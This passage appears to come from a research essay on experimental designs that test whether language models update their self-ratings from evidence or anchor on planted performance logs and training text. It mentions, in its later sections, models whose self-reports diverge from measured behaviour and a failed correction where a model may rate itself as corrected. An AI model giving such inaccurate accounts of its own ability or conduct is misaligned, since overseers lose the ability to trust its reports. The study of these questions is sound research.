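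It also helps to include tasks on which the model's initial self-assessment is badly wrong. When that assessment is accurate, a model that never updates gives the same ratings as one that tracks its actual performance. Yin and colleagues found a possible case when they tested eight models on ten tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult language and reasoning problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted that it would get 80 per cent of word-sorting questions right and got none. There were only 15 questions, and the scorer looked for an exact string in the reply, so the zero may partly reflect formatting. If the zero is real, showing the model its true record on this task should lower its rating considerably, and a rating that stayed high would show that the model was not updating.

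### When the model has reason to trust a false record

The main objection to this design is that *c* measures justified trust and anchoring together, because a rational rater also moves towards a false record if it has no reason to doubt it. By the Bayesian standard, a model with an accurate prior worth 20 tasks should give equal weight to a log of 20 more. It would therefore answer 0.6 in both rows where the record differs from its actual performance, and have a *c* of 0.5.

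Experimenters can separate anchoring from recalibration by keeping the log the same and changing the prompt's description of where it came from. One version presents the log as the verified record of the model's own attempts, and another states that a random-number generator produced the results. Under the second description, an ideal rater's *c* would drop from 0.5 to zero, while an anchored rater's would not change. If a model's *c* is 0.50 under the first description and 0.15 under the second, 0.15 is anchoring and the other 0.35 is a response to evidence. Whether 0.35 is the right size still depends on how reliable the model's prior is.

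A third version could state that the log has an even chance of being genuine. The ideal *c* would then lie between the other two, though probably below halfway, because a log far from the model's own estimate is less likely to be genuine. Kumaran and colleagues varied reliability in a similar way by stating an adviser's accuracy, and models still changed many answers after hearing from the useless adviser. Their experiment tested second opinions on facts, so it doesn't show how models would treat an invented test report.

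A disclaimer only works if the model believes it. People rarely paste in figures they know to be meaningless, so a model might suspect that the log matters. The experimenter can ask the model whether the log was genuine, but only after the rating, so that the question can't affect it. The models that ignored the disclaimer may be the ones that anchor, so it's better to report the result with and without the trials where the model answers wrongly than to drop them all.

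The wording of the request also matters. A model asked "What is your success rate?" may simply repeat a figure from the prompt, as Yin's models did when told to report supplied statistics exactly, whereas "How many of the next 20 tasks will you pass?" asks for a prediction. The model could still base its prediction on a guess about what the experimenter wants, which is another reason to compare prompts that differ only in the stated source.

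### Noisy feedback about one's own ability

Economists have run experiments of this kind on people. In *Managing Self-Confidence* (2022), Markus Möbius and colleagues gave participants noisy feedback about their own ability and compared how they updated their beliefs with Bayes' rule. Participants gave positive feedback substantially more weight than negative feedback and updated too little overall. Both biases were much smaller in a control experiment where the participants' self-image wasn't at stake.

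Noisy feedback suits models too, because a stated error rate makes the ideal response easy to calculate. The question has to have two possible answers, for instance whether the model is in the better half of all models on a set of tasks. Each message says "better half" or "worse half" and is right with a stated probability *q*. In log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, Bayes' rule is simple addition:

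log-odds after = log-odds before ± ln(*q* / (1 − *q*)).

Suppose a model estimates a 0.70 chance that it is in the better half, then receives a bad message, one that places it in the worse half and is right three times in four. Its estimate should fall to 0.44. If it gives the message half the proper weight, its estimate will fall only to 0.57. Fitting separate weights for good and bad messages shows whether the model underreacts to both or treats them differently. A third weight, on the earlier log-odds, shows whether it sticks to its earlier estimate.

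The results for people don't predict those for models. When Kumaran's models received advice, they gave disagreement far more weight than agreement, roughly the opposite of the human pattern. But that disagreement was with answers about a city's latitude, and models might well respond differently to bad news about their own ability.

### Who earned the record, and in what order

Experimenters can adapt the human control experiment for models by showing a model the same log but attributing it to someone else. A recalibrating model will then change its self-rating less than when the log was presented as its own, while an anchored model will change it just as much because the numbers are the same.

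An ideal rater would adjust its self-assessment less for another's log than for its own, but how much less depends on whose log it is. A similar model's results are good evidence of how hard the tasks are, so an ideal rater would use them almost as if they were its own. An experimenter who used such a model's log and found only a small difference between the effects of the two logs could easily mistake good reasoning for anchoring. It would therefore be useful to add a log unrelated to Python, such as a school class's spelling results. An ideal rater would not change its self-assessment in response to that log, so any movement towards the class's score is anchoring.

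Testing for order effects requires a log that lists individual results, because a total such as "8 of 20" has no order. Reversing the list should change the rating only if recency drives it, but one reversal gives just a rough answer. Shuffling the list differently on every trial and regressing the rating on the result in each position is more precise, because it estimates how much each position counts. An ideal rater would weight all positions equally. If the model gave each result 0.8 times the weight of the next one, the last of ten results would count about 7.5 times as much as the first.

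Experimenters have to state in the prompt that the tasks came in random order. Otherwise a log that begins with failures and ends with passes could be evidence that the model was improving, which would make it sensible to give the later results more weight.

Another way to test recency is to keep the log unchanged and put 20 turns of unrelated conversation between it and the rating. The log is still equally good evidence, but it is no longer the last thing the model read. If the rating drifts back towards where it started, the model was giving weight to how recently it had read the log. The drift could also mean that the model lost track of the log in a long conversation, so the experimenter should ask it at the end how many tasks it passed according to the log.

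### Taking the record back

The designs so far tell the model from the start whether to trust the log. A stricter test presents the log as reliable, then retracts it. In the classic experiments, reported in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975) gave people an unfamiliar task, telling genuine suicide notes from fake ones, and used false feedback to convince each participant that they had done well or badly. The researchers then explained that they had chosen the feedback in advance and at random. The participants' opinions of their own ability still leaned towards the false result.

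Ross and colleagues ran two experiments, one with 60 high-school students and one with 144 undergraduates. In the second, observers who watched the feedback and overheard the explanation also kept their mistaken impressions of the participant's ability. The effect therefore doesn't depend on vanity or inside knowledge of oneself, which makes it more plausible that a language model could show it too. But a fuller explanation, which described how such impressions outlast the evidence for them, generally removed the participants' mistaken views of themselves.

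For a model, the experimenter shows the false log, withdraws it and asks for a rating. An ideal rater returns to the rating it would have given without the log, while an anchored rater stays closer to the log. The share of the effect that survives is

(rating after withdrawal − rating without log) / (rating with log − rating without log).

If a model rates itself 0.70 without the log, 0.50 with it and 0.62 after the log is withdrawn, the share of the drop that remains is −0.08/−0.20, or 40 per cent. The withdrawal mustn't repeat the log's figure, because a model might anchor on it again. "Those results were invented" is safe, but "you did not really pass only 40 per cent" shows the number a second time.

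Asking the model to rate itself before the log is withdrawn would show whether the log changed its self-assessment. But models tend to stick to earlier answers that remain in the conversation, so this rating could itself influence the final one. To check for this, the experimenter can ask for the earlier rating in some copies of the conversation and not in others. If the false impression persists after the withdrawal only in the copies with the earlier rating, the model's consistency with its own answer is a better explanation than the log.

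Ross and colleagues thought that people's explanations of their supposed success or failure might make the impression persist. An experiment could test this in models by asking some copies to explain the failures in the log before the log is withdrawn. The explanation ("I tend to mishandle network timeouts") stays in the context after the withdrawal, and the model may treat it as separate evidence. Long conversations between users and models contain many such explanations, so this arm may be the most realistic.

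### Predictions for new tasks

To test whether a model can learn from a log which tasks it fails, the experimenter groups the log's results by kind of task, showing, for example, failures at network code and passes at text processing. The model then estimates its probability of success on each task in a new set and attempts them all. A model that has learned which tasks it fails lowers its estimates for network code and leaves the others about the same. A model that has picked up only the overall pass rate lowers all its estimates, and its AUROC stays the same.

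Here too, testing with both a false log and a true one reveals more than testing with a true one alone. If the log swaps the results for the two kinds of task, a model that uses it as evidence should become worse at predicting its own successes, while a model that follows its actual ability should be unaffected. An ideal rater's AUROC returns to its starting value when it is told in the prompt that the swapped log is invented.

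Yin and colleagues use two useful measures to score a model's estimates across several subjects. The average signed error shows whether the estimates are too high or too low in general. The shape error is what remains after subtracting the average estimate from each estimate and the average success rate from each true success rate. Before seeing any history, DeepSeek-V4-Pro underestimated itself far more than GPT-5.5 did, but their shape errors were nearly identical, at 0.10 and 0.11. DeepSeek's low overall score therefore came almost entirely from the general level of its estimates. However, both models got about 93 per cent of the questions right, so their success rates probably varied little between subjects, and a model that gave every subject the same rating could also have had a small shape error.

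*LUCID* (2026) tests transfer in a related ability, judging whether each step of a mathematical solution is correct. The model received feedback on its own measured bias, including advice to be "less conservative for later steps". In one test, the feedback was based on 489 steps, and the model then judged 1,000 steps from problems not used for the feedback. Its accuracy rose from 78.0 to 83.6 per cent, and its bias went from −6.0 percentage points to +0.2. In a harder test, the feedback was based only on the first halves of solutions, and the model judged steps from the second halves. Accuracy rose from 71.2 to 78.8 per cent, but the bias only shrank from −18.4 percentage points to −8.8.

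The model applied the correction to problems it hadn't seen, so it was doing more than repeating a number. *LUCID* also compares three wordings of the feedback in four runs each, which guards against a result that depends on one phrase. But the feedback was true, so a model that obeyed any instruction to be less strict would also have improved. Feedback that reported the opposite bias would be a more informative test. If the model became stricter and less accurate, it would be following the message, and the prompt could then declare the message false to test whether the model stopped following it.

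### Choices, fresh conversations and outside readers

A model could learn to report lower confidence after seeing bad results without changing its behavior. To check for this, the experimenter replaces the confidence rating with a choice between attempting a task for a dollar if the code passes and taking a smaller sum for certain. A model that maximizes its average winnings should attempt the task when its chance of success exceeds the sure sum in dollars. Varying the sum reveals the point where the model switches. If a bad log lowers its stated confidence from 0.70 to 0.50 but its switching point only from 70 cents to 65, most of the drop in stated confidence did not carry over to its choices.

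A cautious model will switch at a lower sum than its confidence justifies. This matters less if the experimenter compares switching points before and after the log, because the caution affects both. Each offer should appear in a separate conversation, because the number in one offer could anchor the model's response to the next. Even if choices and ratings change together, the model may be anchored, since a false belief about itself would change both. The test is more useful when choices and ratings change differently. Barkan and colleagues' paid contracts combine ratings with choices, but only with true results.

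Asking the same question in a fresh conversation without the log is a weak test for separating anchoring from recalibration, because the weights haven't changed and both an anchored model and a recalibrating one should return to their starting ratings. If the rating stays low, the likely causes are a memory feature that carries notes between conversations or an error in the experiment. A fresh conversation is more informative if it includes the log but not the model's earlier ratings. A lower rating there must come from reading the log, whereas one that appears only in the original conversation may come from the model's tendency to stay consistent with its earlier ratings.

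In the last of these tests, an outside model reads the same text and predicts the first model's success. This applies Binder's test for introspection to a change in rating. A careful outside model's prediction is also a convenient check on how far the rating should have moved, but it can't be the only standard, because the outside model may anchor on the log too.

*Strangers to Themselves* makes a similar comparison without a log. Models' self-reports differed from their measured behaviour by 0.25 on average. Predicting each model's behaviour from the average of *other* models' self-reports gave a slightly smaller error, 0.23. The researchers also asked the models the same questions about "capable AI agents in general". On tests of ability, the models' answers about themselves were only 0.07 higher than their answers about AI agents in one version and 0.02 in the other. If a log changes a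 model's self-rating, experimenters should therefore check whether it changes the model's rating of AI systems in general by the same amount.

### The missing arms in training experiments

In the training version of the claim, new data usually change both what a model has read and what it can do. The crossed design carries over if the experimenter can change one without the other. Starting from a model that passes 70 per cent of a set of Python tasks, four kinds of further training would give these ratings:

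| Training | Tested success afterwards | Rating that follows performance | Rating that echoes the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral text of the same length | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Text stating that the model passes 40% | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Changes that lower success, with no such text | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Both | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The second row could use a few hundred invented documents, such as news items and test reports, that describe this model as poor at Python. The experimenter has to test the model again afterwards, because Tagade's experiments suggest that learning to describe itself differently may change how a model behaves. Weckauff and colleagues did something similar when they trained on claims of consciousness, which raised later self-ratings of misalignment but hardly affected harmful replies. However, the training text was about the assistant's nature and never mentioned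 how well or badly it behaved.

The third row is harder because almost any training data contain content that a model could echo. Adding random noise to the weights avoids this problem but may also damage the model's ability to answer questions about itself. Confused answers can distort the results, as they did in Vaugrante's code models, where they pulled self-ratings towards the middle of the scale. Raising the success rate instead may be easier, using reinforcement learning with rewards for code that passes an automatic test. The model then trains on its own programs and a score, with no text that describes the model as good or bad. The rewards could still teach it that it succeeds often, but that would be a legitimate source of self-knowledge.

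Both rows need a comparison with training that is equally long and equally focused on the assistant. In the study by Weckauff and colleagues, training on denials of consciousness reduced harmful replies, which the extra training steps alone might have explained. They could test this because they had also trained a model on 600 examples in which the assistant claimed to be self-aware. That model didn't show the same reduction, so the content of the data apparently matters.

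Some useful cases arise by accident, as in the smaller trivia models of Vaugrante and colleagues, where correct answers failed to undo most of the harm but the self-ratings fell anyway. An experimenter can look for such cases deliberately by saving many checkpoints (copies of the model at different points in training) across several runs. The experimenter can then pair checkpoints that have just seen the same corrective data but behave differently, and pair others that behave alike after different data. If ratings follow behaviour, they will differ within the first kind of pair and agree within the second, whereas the echo account predicts the reverse.

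Persistence is easier to test after training than in a conversation. Researchers could train the model on a few hundred further examples about cooking, so that the performance text is no longer the latest data. This would probably not affect the model's Python ability. If its self-rating returned to its old level, that would suggest that recency had mattered. If the rating stayed low, that would show only that the text had a lasting effect, as ordinary learning of a false fact would too.

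### Noise, scale limits and regression to the mean

Models give different answers when asked the same question twice, so a difference between two ratings may be random variation. Every experiment needs an arm in which the model rates itself again after reading text of similar length that contains no evidence. Kumaran and colleagues used their condition with a hidden answer and blank advice as this control. Harshavardhan's neutral follow-up questions rule out a user's approval as a cause, but they still make the model write more text, so they don't adequately control for the effects of the model's own words.

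The limits of the rating scale can make an unbiased model look biased. If a model starts at 0.95, good news can raise its rating by at most 0.05, while bad news can lower it by up to 0.95, which would look like an overreaction to bad news. Starting ratings near the middle avoid this. Measuring changes in log-odds also helps, though the experimenter must then decide how to treat a rating of exactly 1, whose log-odds are infinite.

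Ratings of character have the same problem at the bottom of the scale. Before any retraining, the largest GPT-4.1 model that Vaugrante and colleagues tested scored 0.00 on four of the six word pairs they asked about, such as good and evil, so no training could have lowered those ratings. After retraining on the bad trivia answers, its ratings ranged from 0.56 for good versus evil to 0.89 for helpful versus unhelpful. The size of a shift therefore depends heavily on the question, and comparing one scale before training with a different one afterwards would be meaningless.

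Regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme measurements to be followed by more ordinary ones, can spoil the crossed design at the first step. Suppose a model has a 70 per cent chance of passing each task in a set, and the experimenter puts the tasks it fails on a single attempt into a "hard" pool. The model will pass about 70 per cent of them on the next attempt, so a self-rating of 0.7 on this pool would be right, but an experimenter relying on the first attempt would call the model very overconfident. Sorting the tasks by one set of attempts and measuring performance on another avoids this error. Checkpoints chosen for being unusually harmful need a second measurement for the same reason.

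Ratings also regress toward the mean. If only the most confident models receive a bad report, their ratings will probably fall whatever the report contains, so the experiment has to choose at random which models receive it. Weckauff and colleagues acknowledge a related problem in their score-prediction task, where any rater with limited information tends to guess too close to the middle. They found the same errors when models rated one another's replies and when models rated their own replies presented as another system's, so these errors are poor evidence of a distorted self-image.

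### How many trials are needed

The number of trials depends on how small a shift the experimenter wants to detect and how much ratings vary. To compare two arms of equal size with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of finding a real shift, the usual formula is

trials per arm = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation)² / (shift)².

For a shift of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.2, this is 2 × 7.84 × 0.04/0.0025, or about 250 trials per arm. Detecting a shift half as large, 0.025, takes four times as many, about 1,000. In the crossed design, 250 trials with each log means about 125 in each of the four cells. Since the two logs differ by 0.4, a shift of 0.05 corresponds to a *c* of 0.125, and an experiment of this size would usually fail to detect a much smaller *c*.

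Comparing the effect of a trusted log with that of an invented one takes more trials than detecting a simple shift, because the experimenter is looking for a difference between two effects. Detecting a difference of 0.05 takes about 500 trials in each of the four combinations of log and stated source, or 2,000 in all. Rating the same tasks in both arms reduces the number of trials needed. If the two ratings of a task have a correlation of 0.7, about 75 pairs are enough to detect a simple shift of 0.05.

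The trials must be independent, and running one prompt 250 times doesn't produce 250 independent trials. If the experimenter writes 25 logs and runs each ten times, and ratings of the same log correlate at 0.3, the 250 ratings carry about as much information as 68 independent ones. It's better to write more logs than to repeat the same ones.

In training experiments, the independent unit is the training run. Thousands of ratings from one retrained model describe that model precisely, but they don't show how a model trained on the same data with another random seed would respond. If average ratings varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05, detecting a shift of 0.10 would take about four runs per arm by the same formula. In practice it would take a few more, because the formula underestimates the number needed when there are so few runs.

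The table lists what each account predicts for the main designs, along with published experiments that have carried them out at least in part:

| Design | Recalibrating rater | Anchored or echoing rater | Run so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| False record with stated reliability | Moves only as far as the source deserves | Moves even if the record is invented | Partly: Kumaran and colleagues, with advice |
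| Same results in reverse order | No change | No change if anchored on the total; a recency-driven rater follows the latest results | Partly: Barkan and colleagues used every order of tasks |
| Record attributed to another system | Moves less, or not at all | Moves as far as before | Partly: Kumaran and colleagues, with single answers |
| Record withdrawn | Returns to the starting rating | Stays near the record | With people: Ross and colleagues |
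| Predictions for new tasks | Ratings fall where the record shows failures | All ratings fall | Partly: Yin and colleagues and *LUCID*, with true records |
| Bets or refusals | Choices change with ratings | Ratings may change alone | Partly: Barkan and colleagues, with true results |
| Fresh conversation without the record | Returns to the starting rating | Returns to the starting rating | Partly: Harshavardhan, with no record |
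| Outside model reads the same text | Outsider may match it | Outsider may match it | Partly: *Strangers to Themselves*, with no record |
| Training on text about performance only | No change | Moves towards the text | Partly: Weckauff and colleagues, with claims of consciousness |
| Changed performance without such text | Follows performance | No change | Partly: *Anosognosia in LLMs*, with compressed models |
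| Correction that fails | Still rates itself as harmful | Rates itself as corrected | Yes, by accident: Vaugrante and colleagues |
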